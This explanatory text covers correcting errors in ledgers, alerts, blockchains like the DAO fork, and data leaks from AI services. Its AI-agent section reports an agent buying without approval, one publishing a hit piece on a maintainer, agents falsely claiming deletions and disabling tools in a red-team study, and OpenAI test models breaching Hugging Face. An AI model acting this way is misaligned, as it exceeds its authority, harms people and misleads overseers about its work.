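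The fall in price also hurt customers who had not received any bitcoin by mistake. Some saw bitcoin drop 17% and sold in a panic, and correcting the ledger did not make up their losses. Bithumb promised them 110% of the difference between their sale price and a reference price (Financial News, 2026). *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026) reports that the exchange paid affected users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in total. South Korea's Financial Services Commission plans to make exchanges strictly liable for losses that their data-processing errors cause users, according to its *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026).

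### Hawaii's false missile alert

Cash can make up for a bad sale price, but a sender can do less about a false message. On January 13, 2018, at 8:07 a.m., Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. The warning included the words "this is not a drill".

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US communications, published its findings that April in *Report and Recommendations* (2018). A supervisor had begun an unannounced drill during a shift change by playing a recorded message. The recording contained the word "exercise" but also, by mistake, "this is not a drill". One officer, who later wrote that they had believed the attack was real, selected the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt.

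Hawaii's alert software showed the same confirmation prompt for a test as for a live alert, so the prompt left out the most important fact, which was whether the alert was live. Citibank's warning had similarly left out the amount. A clearer prompt might not have helped in Hawaii, because the officer thought a missile was coming. Requiring a second person to approve the alert probably would have helped, since others in the room understood that it was a drill.

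The agency confirmed within about three minutes that there was no missile, and it cancelled the alert about two minutes later. This stopped the system from sending the warning to phones that hadn't yet received it, but did not remove it from the others. Telling people that the warning was false required a new message, which nobody had prepared.

Staff posted a correction on social media at 8:20, but it reached only people who were looking there. Staff then had to work out which type of official alert they could use for a correction, and consulted the Federal Emergency Management Agency. A supervisor started writing the message at 8:31 and sent it at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alert. If the state agency had kept a correction ready, it could have sent it when it cancelled the alert, more than half an hour earlier. The agency has since prepared one and now requires two people to send an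 alert.

Even an immediate correction to Hawaii's 2018 false missile alert would have come after people had run for shelter or called their families to say goodbye. One man had a heart attack that morning and later sued the state. In *This Is Not a Drill* (2020), Jones and Silver looked for signs of anxiety in the Twitter posts of people in Hawaii. Among users who had shown little anxiety before the alert, anxiety settled at a slightly higher level afterwards. A false alarm may also make people slower to believe the next warning, and a correction can do little to prevent that.

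### Rewinding an email system

A correction is easier to deliver when the sender knows who has seen the original. In *Undo for Operators* (2003), Aaron Brown and David Patterson of the University of California, Berkeley, describe an email store they built that tracked this. It recorded each event, such as a message arriving or a user moving it to a folder, before the event reached the mail server.

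Suppose a faulty filter has been deleting genuine messages for two days. The operator rewinds the server to a moment before the fault, repairs the filter, and replays the recorded actions. The deleted messages come back, and users keep the rest of their mail and their folder changes. Replay comes close to selective undo because, unlike restoring a two-day-old backup, it keeps the mail that has arrived since.

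Replay can also change something a user has already seen. If the operator's repair adds a virus filter, the filter may remove a message that someone read yesterday. The system compared the replay's results with what it had previously shown users. If a user might notice a difference, the system could compensate by leaving a message that explained the change. If nobody had opened the original message, the system could remove it without explanation because, in Gray's terms, an incoming message committed when someone read it.

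Explaining changes in the mailbox keeps the user from being confused, but it doesn't reverse what the user did after reading a message. If the user paid a fake invoice, rewinding the mail server won't reverse the payment. Rewinding and replaying works well for email because people already expect messages to arrive late or out of order. They would be much less forgiving of a bank that replayed two days of payments and arrived at different balances.

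### Purchases and posts by AI agents

In February 2025, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery charges and tip. Fowler had not asked it to buy anything (*I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life*, 2025), and OpenAI had designed Operator to request approval before a purchase. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an order like this is usually R2, since a shop can cancel or refund it, but many people wouldn't bother to ask over such a small amount.

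In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting program matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. His account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), describes how the agent then published a blog post attacking his character and motives. The agent later posted an apology, but by then other people had read and discussed the attack. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article it had to retract, because an AI tool had invented quotations that the article attributed to Shambaugh. An anonymous person who came forward as the agent's operator denied having told it to write the post, a denial that is hard to verify.

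An agent's claim to have cleaned up after itself also needs checking. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents email accounts and broad control of their own machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Others said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. The laboratory test was designed to provoke failures, so it doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use. But someone who relies on a false report of deletion may decide not to warn the people whose information is exposed.

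### Retries that pay twice

When an agent fails partway through a job, its operator may roll it back to an earlier saved copy of its notes and progress and let it continue from there. The rollback can itself cause a mistaken payment.

Suppose an agent has to pay a $400 invoice. The software saves the agent's state, the agent sends the payment request, and the payment company transfers the money. The agent then crashes before recording the result. The operator restores the saved state, in which the invoice is still unpaid, and the agent pays it again. The restore worked as intended, but the supplier has received $800.

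In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that a long-running agent's state includes its effects on the outside world, such as a half-completed purchase, together with links to the records that authorised them. On this view, the operator in the example restored only part of the agent's state. The researchers surveyed 435 works and found more research on how agents store and retrieve information than on how they recover from mistakes.

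The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that makes a repeated request count only once. The agent's software creates the key before the first attempt and sends it with the payment request. If the same key arrives again, the payment company returns the original result without moving more money. Stripe works this way, and it rejects a repeated key if the details, such as the amount, have changed. Google's unique names for cron launches serve the same purpose.

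An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only if the restored agent sends the same key again. If the software generates a random key each time the agent calls the payment tool, the second request will have a new key and the payment company will treat it as a new payment. It's safer to derive the key from something that stays the same, such as the invoice number, or to save it before the first request in a place the restore won't erase. The payment company must also still have the key on record. Stripe can discard keys after 24 hours, so an operator who restores an agent later than that should check the payment records before letting it continue.

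A restored AI agent may not repeat its earlier request, a problem ordinary programs mostly don't have. It might split a $400 invoice into two $200 payments or buy the same part from another supplier. If the agent writes its own idempotency keys, it may give these requests new ones, and a second supplier would have no record of the first order anyway. The software around the agent therefore needs its own list of completed payments, stored where restoring the agent can't erase it, and should check each new request against the task as well as the key. The same list can record sent emails, since senders can't rely on ordinary email to discard duplicates.

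## Reversing transactions by collective agreement: The DAO in 2016

Bithumb could correct its own ledger, but a public blockchain has no owner who can do that. In July 2016, most of the people running Ethereum, a blockchain launched a year earlier, agreed to reverse a theft. They moved about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into a refund contract without the permission that such a transfer ordinarily needs. Investors could then get their money back, but Ethereum split into two blockchains.

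A blockchain is a record of transactions copied across many computers, called nodes. On Ethereum in 2016, miners gathered new transactions into blocks and earned ether for adding them to the record. Every node checked each block against the rules in its own software and rejected any block that broke them. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that can hold money and pay it out. Nobody could change an installed contract's code unless the contract itself provided a way.

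### How the fund paid the same investor repeatedly

The DAO was a smart contract that worked as an investment fund. People bought its tokens with ether and could then vote on how to invest the money. An investor who wanted to leave had to split off a "child" fund, which ran the same code, and move their share into it.

Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, traced the flaw to the order of steps in a split. The contract looked up the investor's balance, moved that share to the child, sent the investor any reward owed, and only then set the balance to zero. On Ethereum, sending a payment to another contract also runs that contract's code. The attacker therefore had the reward sent to a contract that immediately asked for another split.

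Suppose the attacker's share is worth 10 ether:

1. The DAO reads a balance of 10 and moves 10 ether to the child.
2. It sends the reward, which starts the attacker's code.
3. That code requests another split. The balance is still 10, so The DAO moves another 10 ether.
4. After 20 rounds the child holds 200 ether. The attacker's code stops asking, the unfinished splits complete one after another, and each sets the balance to zero.

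Programmers call this reentrancy, because the program starts again before its first run has finished. If The DAO had set the balance to zero before sending anything, the second request would have moved nothing. Gray's cash dispenser follows the safe order by paying out last. Hacking Distributed's *Reentrancy Woes in Smart Contracts* (2016) similarly advises programmers to avoid calling outside code from a contract, or to do it last if they must.

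The DAO's creators knew about this kind of flaw, and Daian notes that they had already fixed it in a planned update. But the contract holding the money could not easily be updated, so the fix did not protect the people whose ether it held.

The attack began on June 17, 2016. By late June, according to Hacking Distributed (2016), ether worth about $53 million was in a child fund nicknamed the Dark DAO. "White hat" hackers had used the same flaw to move the remaining ether into their own fund before anyone else could steal it. Returning only the white hats' part would have given investors 0.70 ether for each ether they had put in. The attacker therefore held about 30% of the fund, or roughly 3.6 million of its 12 million ether. Daian's figure of $150 million is close to the value of the whole fund.

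### Why there was time to act

The attacker's ether was still inside a child fund, whose rules also applied to the attacker. On the day of the attack, Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, explained that nobody could withdraw the ether for about 27 days (Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*). That period ended on July 14, six days before the community moved the money, so a second delay also mattered. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) explains that converting a child fund back into ether would take another 34 days, and that replacing its contract would take at least seven.

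The developers had added these delays to make it hard for investors to take money out, not to stop thieves, and the delays trapped honest investors as well. Anyone who tried to leave ended up in a child fund with the same flaw, where the attacker could follow and rob them. Still, the delays worked much like the ten-minute delay on the car-rental company's outgoing email. The attacker had changed The DAO's records but could not yet spend the ether, so a correction could still reach all of it.

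Hacking Distributed estimated that investors would lose between 30% and 100% of their money if nobody intervened. The amount would depend on what happened to the white hats' fund, which was exposed to the same attack.

### The freeze that miners abandoned

Buterin first proposed a soft fork, which tightens the rules in a way that older software can still accept. Miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs. This would change no past transactions and would leave time to decide what to do with the money.

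The developers put the choice to a vote of miners. Ethereum measures computation in gas, and miners can adjust the maximum amount of gas in a block. According to *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016), miners who supported the freeze would lower this limit from 4.7 million. If the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, expected around June 30, the freeze would take effect. A few approved accounts could still withdraw the frozen ether and return it to its owners.

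Two days before the soft fork was expected to start, three researchers on the blog Hacking Distributed showed that it would let anyone clog the network for almost nothing. Normally, a sender pays for the computation even when a transaction fails. Under the soft fork, miners would have to leave a forbidden transaction out of the block, so they could not collect a fee for it.

An attacker could therefore send a program that did a million rounds of heavy computation and touched the Dark DAO only in its last line. The miner would have to run the whole program to find this out, then discard the work unpaid. The attacker could also offer an enormous fee to make miners run the program first, and would never have to pay it. Miners would then produce mostly empty blocks.

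Scanning for the Dark DAO's address wouldn't have solved this, because a program can disguise an address and compute it while running. No general method can determine what every program will do without running it. Other remedies, such as banning senders who had tried the attack, would only have made it somewhat more expensive.

Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, confirmed the problem the same day and suggested that miners vote against the freeze until someone found a better solution. Lange also noted that no ether could leave the affected funds before July 14. The lock gave the community time to discover that the fix was bad and drop it, time that Knight Capital's staff did not have.

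Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argues that this weakness affects the freeze and any other attempt by a majority of miners to exclude transactions based on what those transactions do when they run.

### What the hard fork changed

The remaining option was a hard fork, which *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) defines as a change that isn't backwards compatible. Nodes running the old software reject the new blocks, so the blockchain splits unless everyone upgrades or the old version dies out.

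*EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) describes what the fork did. At block 1,920,000, on July 20, it moved all the ether in 116 listed accounts to a new contract called WithdrawDAO. The list included The DAO, its child funds and the accounts holding their surplus. Ethereum's other rules stayed the same. Investors could then exchange every 100 tokens for one ether, the rate given in *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016). Some investors had paid more than that, and the surplus went to a trustee to distribute. WithdrawDAO took an investor's tokens before it paid out, which avoided the order of steps that had made The DAO vulnerable.

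The fork left the attacker's transactions of June 17 in Ethereum's history, along with everyone else's, and added a new transfer that offset them. This makes it closer to Gray's compensating transaction than to a rollback, although Fortune (2016) described it as a "full rollback" that essentially rewrote the ledger, and people still often describe it this way. Restoring the whole blockchain to its state before the attack would have created the later-writer problem for every user of Ethereum, because it would have erased 33 days of payments between people who had nothing to do with The DAO.

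An ordinary transfer needs a signature from the account's owner or permission from the contract's code, but this transfer had neither. It worked because the people running the nodes installed software that allowed it once. Detrio calls it an "irregular state change".

About 85% of miners were working on the new chain when Buterin (2016) announced the fork in *Hard Fork Completed*. CoinDesk reported that 43% of the money had left the refund contract within about six hours. The refund did not compensate people outside the fund who had sold ether after the attack. The price of ether fell from about $20 on June 17, as implied by Hacking Distributed's valuation, to about $12.50 after the fork, as implied by CoinDesk's figures.

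### A vote with about 5% turnout

Ethereum had no procedure for a decision like this. When Wilcke announced the plan on July 15, he wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation, which supported the software's development, nor any other single body could make the decision. The developers used an existing website, Carbonvote, which weighted each person's vote by the ether they held. The result would determine whether Geth, the main Ethereum program, followed the fork by default. Wilcke blamed the short notice on the approaching deadline.

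The fork won 87.28% of the vote, but Buterin's *Notes on Blockchain Governance* (2017) put turnout at only 4.5%. It was probably nearer 5.5%, since holders voted with about 4.5 million of the 82 million ether then in existence. Either way, the votes in favour represented less than 5% of all ether, and roughly a quarter of that came from a single address. Buterin acknowledges that low turnout makes a vote look less legitimate and lets someone with a small share of the coins swing it.

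*Blockchain Technology Overview* nevertheless describes the result as agreement by a clear majority of users. The vote doesn't support that, and even the 85% of miners is weaker evidence than it looks. At the mining pool Ethpool, 65% of the vote was against supporting the fork. The pool supported it anyway, because the other large pools were doing so and mining on an abandoned chain would probably have earned nothing. Buterin's essay explains that people benefit from making the same choice as everyone else, so they use a vote to predict what others will choose.

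*The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes the fork as an emergency intervention by a fairly small group of influential people, which others then ratified by adopting it. That description seems about right. Adoption was a real choice, since Geth had an option to refuse the fork, but by July 20 refusing had become much harder.

### Code is law, and the duty to investors

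Opponents of the fork often argued that "code is law", meaning that whatever a contract's code allows is permitted. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* questions whether there had been a hack. Nobody had specified what The DAO was supposed to do, so the code was its own "fine print", and the attacker had read it more carefully than the developers. If the attacker had lost money through a misunderstanding, the developers would presumably have kept it.

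The argument is weak as an account of what the code meant. The contract set an investor's balance to zero after a split, which would have been pointless if investors were entitled to the same money repeatedly. The argument is much stronger as an objection to intervention. The same post asks how smart contracts are any better than paper ones if people can reverse them. Someone who had chosen Ethereum because nobody could overrule a contract had reason to feel misled, even if they hated to see a thief keep the money.

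Supporters could reply that the investors' only mistake was trusting a faulty program, and that returning their money took nothing from anyone with a fair claim to it. The sum was also too large to ignore. The DAO held about 14% of all ether, and the attacker's part alone was over 4%. But the fund's size also supports the critics who, according to Fortune, complained of conflicts of interest, since many of the people voting on the refund presumably expected to receive some of it.

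*Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) raises the questions of what should happen to the 12.72% who voted no and who would be responsible if a majority approved a fork because of false information, but it settles neither. Outvoted shareholders usually have no way to opt out of a decision like this, but the minority here could keep running the old software, and some did.

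### Two records of the same money

Miners who rejected the fork produced their own block 1,920,000 under the old rules, and their chain became known as Ethereum Classic. Its supporters wrote in a declaration of independence that the blockchain represents "absolute truth". Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the Ethereum Foundation put its resources into the forked chain but did not oppose the other one.

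Both chains shared the same history up to the split, so anyone who held 10 ether beforehand held 10 on each chain afterward. The attacker lost the ether on the new chain but kept about 3.6 million coins on Ethereum Classic. People soon began to trade coins on that chain, so the fork reduced the value of the theft without cancelling it.

The white hats also still held their share of the fund on Ethereum Classic. On August 10 they moved 2.9 million of these coins to Poloniex, an exchange, to convert them into ether. They converted about 14% before Poloniex froze the rest, which it returned at the end of the month. The white hats then set up a second refund contract, on Ethereum Classic, for investors who had already received a refund on the other chain.

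Payments could also happen twice, because a signed transaction at first looked the same on both chains. If Alice sent Bob 10 ether on the new chain, Bob could copy her signed message onto Ethereum Classic and take 10 of her coins there too, which is called a replay attack. Buterin warned people who wanted to use the old chain to take precautions, and told everyone else not to worry. This was reasonable advice for someone who considered the old coins worthless, but exchanges had to guard against replays because they held coins for customers. Ethereum Classic changed its software to prevent replays in January 2017, almost six months after the split.

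### Parity: an easier repair that holders rejected

In November 2017, a user took control of a contract containing code that 587 digital wallets relied on, and made the contract delete itself. Parity, a company that also made one of the main Ethereum programs, had written the code. Without it, nobody could withdraw the roughly 514,000 ether in the wallets, then worth about $150 million.

Technically, this was an easier case than The DAO. Nobody had taken the ether, so there was no deadline for stopping a thief. EIP-999, a proposal published in April 2018, would have put a corrected version of the deleted code back at its old address so that the owners could use their wallets again. The change itself would not have moved any money, and no later buyer would have lost anything.

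In a vote weighted by ether, about 55% opposed the proposal and 39% supported it. The developers never adopted it, and the ether is still frozen. Some opponents objected to changing the rules to benefit a company that had twice released faulty wallet code. Others feared that each exception would make the next one harder to refuse. The loss was also less widely shared, at about 0.5% of all ether, compared with around 15% for The DAO, so fewer voters stood to gain from the repair.

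Opposition to such forks seems to have hardened after that. Buterin later asked on Twitter how much ether a hack would have to put at risk before people would support another fork like the one in 2016. The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork* reports that most respondents said no amount would justify it. The poll covers only people who chose to answer, and they might have felt differently if they had lost ether themselves, but the result is consistent with how holders voted on EIP-999.

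### Bybit: money that would not wait

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about 401,000 ether and some related tokens, worth about $1.5 billion in total, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The thieves had tampered with the web page that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff saw a routine transaction while signing a different one. Arthur Hayes, a founder of the exchange BitMEX, was among those who publicly raised the idea of rolling Ethereum back.

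Tim Beiko, who coordinated the work of Ethereum's core developers, explained why the 2016 remedy wouldn't work for Bybit. The DAO's code had a flaw that anyone could see on the blockchain, and it had locked the stolen ether for a month. Bybit's transaction had valid signatures and looked legitimate on the blockchain. The thieves could also move the ether immediately. They spread it over many accounts within hours and converted most of it to bitcoin within about a month, roughly as long as the community took to prepare the 2016 fork. By then, a targeted transfer would have had to take ether from the people who had bought it.

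The alternative was a true rollback, which would have returned every account to its balance before the theft. Beiko objected that this would reverse the Ethereum half of a deal but not the other half. Suppose someone had sold 100 ether to an exchange that afternoon and withdrawn the dollars to a bank account. After a rollback, the seller would have both the ether and the dollars, and the exchange would have neither. In 2016 few businesses depended on Ethereum, but by 2025 there were lending services, dollar-backed tokens, and bridges, which let people move assets between blockchains. A rollback could have left all of them with records that no longer matched what they owed.

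Bybit covered the loss itself with loans and purchases of ether, and customers could keep withdrawing their money. This removed the strongest argument for a collective reversal, that ordinary holders would otherwise bear the loss.

### When a collective reversal works

A group can reverse a theft in this way only under three conditions. The money has to stay in known accounts until people have agreed on the change and installed it, the correction has to reach the money without undoing other people's later transactions, and the operators have to want the change enough to accept a possible split in the blockchain. The DAO met all three conditions, Parity failed only the last, and Bybit failed at least the first two. These conditions can be easier to meet on other blockchains, particularly where fewer operators have to agree.

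On May 22, 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, and moved about $60 million of it to Ethereum through a bridge. Sui's validators, the operators who approve its transactions, then refused to process anything from the attacker's accounts, which trapped the other $162 million. This was essentially the freeze that Ethereum's miners had abandoned, but it didn't create the same opening for people to make operators run computations without paying fees. The stolen assets on Sui were in ordinary accounts, so validators could identify the transactions to block by who had signed them, without running them. On Ethereum, anyone could send a transaction that touched the Dark DAO, and miners had to run it to find out.

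A week later, validators and others with a stake in the network voted to move the trapped assets without the attacker's signature, with 90.9% of the voting stake in favour. Cetus recovered about 73% of its losses this way and had to cover the rest with its own reserves and a loan. Sui had only a little over 100 validators, which helps to explain how they could freeze the money within hours, but also means that a fairly small group can freeze any other user's money.

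In the last week of 2025, an attacker exploited a flaw in another blockchain, Flow, to create counterfeit tokens, then moved about $3.9 million off the network. The Flow Foundation halted the network and at first planned to roll it back to before the attack, which would have erased several hours of everyone's transactions. Companies that ran bridges objected. The rollback would have duplicated money that people had moved from Flow to other blockchains in those hours, and wiped out money they had moved into Flow. The foundation gave up the plan, restarted Flow with its history intact, and arranged for the counterfeit tokens to be destroyed.

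## Responding to data exposed by AI services

Sui's validators could take Cetus's coins back from the attacker because a coin can be in only one account at a time. But someone who copies a medical record still has the copy after the clinic secures the original. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class disclosure, meaning information reaching someone who should not have it, as irreversible. The company responsible can still make some kinds of leaked information useless and warn the people affected by the rest.

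### What a company can replace and what it can't

Access keys are the easiest exposed data to deal with because they can be replaced. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes someone pasting code into a chatbot with a working Amazon cloud key tied to a Brazilian lending company. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats that researchers use as training data, and people copied that collection about 18 times. Nobody could realistically find every copy, but if the lender replaced the key, the old one would be useless in all of them. If the chat had instead revealed a borrower's depression, the lender could not have fixed the exposure this way, because a person's health history can't be replaced.

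| Information | What the owner or company can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Password or access key | Replace it, so every copy stops working | Anything an intruder copied or changed beforehand |
| Payment card number | Issue a new card and refund fraudulent charges | The name and address that leaked with it |
| Fingerprint or face scan | Stop accepting it as a login | The person has the same finger and face everywhere else |
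| Health details | Warn the person | Whoever read them still knows |
| Private conversation | Warn the person | Readers also know about the other people it mentions |
| Trade secret | Ask a court to stop a rival from using it | The rival can't unlearn it |

A leaked key remains dangerous until someone replaces it. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and training data, and found 221,303 credentials that still worked. Truffle sells tools for finding leaked keys, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers, and many of the credentials opened nearly empty tutorial databases. But one gave access to personal information about an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people. Replacing that key would prevent further access with it but would not delete any copies people had already made.

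### Four leaks with ordinary causes

In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT's cache, a fast temporary store of user information, showed some users other people's data. The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. Requests went out in one queue and replies came back in another. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive it. Usually the reply was of the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes the type matched and a user saw someone else's details.

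OpenAI traced the worst of ChatGPT's data exposure to a server change at 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, which caused many more cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period, including names, addresses and the last four digits of cards. OpenAI believed that far fewer people's details had reached someone else, because another subscriber had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page at the wrong moment. Some users also saw the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the fault, improved its logging to show when the fault was happening, and notified the subscribers who may have been affected. It couldn't rule out earlier cases.

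Microsoft's leak lasted much longer. Its AI researchers had published image-recognition models with an Azure download link. Such a link can be limited to a single file, but this one opened the whole storage account. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account also held 38 terabytes of private files, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. The link also let visitors change files, so someone could have planted malicious code in the published models.

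The link went public on July 20, 2020. It was due to expire in October 2021, but someone extended it to 2051. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported it on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft revoked it two days later, 1,069 days after it appeared. Microsoft (2023) concluded that the leak had exposed no customer data. It also acknowledged that its scanner had found the link earlier, but the company had wrongly dismissed the finding as a false alarm.

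Similar mistakes are still happening. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that 302.ai, which offers access to many AI models, left 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, in open storage on Azure. *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a slightly higher count. The researchers who found the files did not confirm any malicious access.

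In January 2025, Wiz looked through the public web addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and within minutes found a database that required no password. It held more than a million log entries, dating back to January 6, with users' chats and access keys in plain text. Wiz doesn't say when the database became public, so strangers may have had access for anywhere from hours to weeks.

Wiz had no contact at DeepSeek, so its researchers wrote about the exposed database to every email address and LinkedIn profile they could find. Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security* reports that the company locked the database within 30 minutes, and reports no evidence that anyone else had found it. Wiz's co-founder, Ami Luttwak, told Satter of Reuters that the database was so easy to find that Wiz was probably not the first to find it. Both statements can be true, but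 Luttwak's is the better guide for someone whose chats were in the logs.

### Shared chats in search engines

In the summer of 2025, people found that strangers could read their ChatGPT conversations through Google. When users created a link to share a chat, they could tick an option that let search engines find it. The option was off by default and carried a warning, but many people who ticked it don't seem to have understood what it did. OpenAI withdrew the option. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's security chief, who called it a "short-lived experiment" that gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

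The known size of the leak kept growing. Fortune (2025) reported more than 4,500 indexed chats. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reports that OpenAI had nearly 50,000 removed from Google's index, but it also found 110,000 in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public library of saved web pages. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that a researcher had copied nearly 100,000 of the indexed chats. Other services had the same problem. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* describes archived conversations with several companies' chatbots, and Fortune found chats with Grok, xAI's chatbot, in Google's results that August.

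Removing a page from a search index makes it harder to find, but the page itself and other people's copies may still be online. Wccftech reports that the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, said the archive had received no large-scale request to exclude shared ChatGPT links. The archived chats later seem to have disappeared. Hakan writes in *Fetching websites from the Wayback Machine* that they would no longer open, but that the Washington Post had by then analysed 47,000 shared chats. Removing chats from an archive does not affect the copies on a researcher's or a newspaper's computers.

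Outsiders certainly read the data in this leak. The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) describes two chats that journalists found. In one, an Italian lawyer asked how a multinational could obtain land from an indigenous community in the Amazon. In the other, an Egyptian asked for help writing criticism of the country's authoritarian regime. The Egyptian would be in danger if even one official had read the chat before anyone removed it.

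### Two exposures in 2026

The best record of an intruder's actions comes from Hugging Face, where an intruder spent a weekend in July 2026 inside several internal systems. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a "limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials that the company's services used, but gives no number of records. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or datasets. When it published the disclosure on July 16, it was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer data.

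Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was a system of AI agents, but not which model they ran on. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused the incident during a test of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Hugging Face could then ask OpenAI what the agents had copied and where the copies were, which victims of a leak rarely have the chance to do.

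The other exposure involved inference providers, companies that run AI models on their own servers and charge for the answers. From July to November 2026, a team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to popular AI services. Each prompt contained canaries: planted passwords, web addresses and cloud keys that existed nowhere else, so anyone who used one must have got it from the prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the canaries revealed break-ins at three providers. In the summary *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, BagheeraAltered (2026) reports that strangers opened the planted addresses and tried the cloud keys.

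The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, but none of the three providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*. Intermediaries had also read prompts and passed them to companies that should never have received them, including prompts marked for zero data retention, a setting under which the provider is supposed to keep nothing after answering. OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' prompts to many providers, removed three providers from its platform, withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 model connections and notified customers who might have been affected. It said nobody had broken into its own systems. It is still unclear how many real customers' prompts strangers read, since the canaries could track only Dragos's own prompts.

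### The response, in order

The first job is to close access, because more people may read the data the longer it stays exposed. Closing access can break other things, however. Wiz explains that Azure had no way to cancel a link like Microsoft's individually. Microsoft had to replace the account's master key, which cancelled every other link signed with it. An operator who doesn't know what depends on the key will be tempted to hesitate, much as Knight did with its router.

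Next, someone has to copy the logs before an automatic clean-up deletes them or an engineer rebuilds the server. If an employee has pasted confidential data into a public chatbot, this step may need to come first. *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) puts preserving evidence before containing the risk. That order makes sense in this case because deleting the chat could destroy the only record of what the employee shared.

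Breach logs may contain credentials, so a company that uploads them to an outside AI service risks another disclosure. Hugging Face wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It used an open model on its own machines instead, which also kept the credentials in the logs there.

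The third step should be to replace every key the intruder could have reached. Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew about, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised users to replace their own. Only the customer can replace a key they pasted into a chat, so the service should tell customers to do this without waiting for the full investigation.

The company then has to find out who read the data. It should also ask search engines and archives to remove any public copies, giving them the exact web addresses, and later check that the pages are gone. It can ask known recipients to delete their copies and confirm in writing that they have done so, though it usually cannot verify this.

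Notification can't wait until the rest of the response is finished. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company responsible for personal data must report a breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The exception is a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, which might include the theft of a laptop with strong encryption. The company must also tell the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is likely to be high, as it almost certainly would be if their conversations about suicide were leaked.

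The 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator starts when a company becomes aware of a leak, so a leak can go undetected for three years without the company missing the deadline. A supplier that handles data for another company must alert that company without undue delay, which matters for AI services because a prompt may pass through several firms. The law also allows a company to report in stages. For example, on the third day it can tell the regulator that it has found an open database of chats, and add the number of people affected later.

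### When "no evidence of misuse" means no logs

Companies often announce after a leak that they have found no evidence of misuse. This is reassuring only if misuse would have left evidence. Azure did not record who used a link unless someone had switched on logging for that storage account, which cost extra. By default it kept only summary figures for up to 93 days, about 9% of the time Microsoft's link was public. Even full logs would have needed careful reading to identify misuse, because Microsoft had invited the public to download models through that link.

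A company can truthfully report that it found no sign of a stranger reading an exposed file, even if its logs would probably have missed it. How reassuring that finding is depends on the logs. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a stranger read the file. If its logs would have shown this 95% of the time, finding no sign lowers the chance to about 2%. If they would have shown it only 9% of the time, the chance falls only to 28%.

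A company's statement about misuse covers only what the company can observe. It may see someone download a file, but blackmail or identity theft happens elsewhere, perhaps years later. Canaries, such as keys planted in the data, raise an alarm when someone uses them, whether or not the provider keeps logs. But a thief who ignores the planted keys and reads only users' medical questions won't set them off. A company that can't tell whether anyone read an exposed file should assume that someone did, and should state in its notice which period its logs cover.

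### Why chat logs reveal so much

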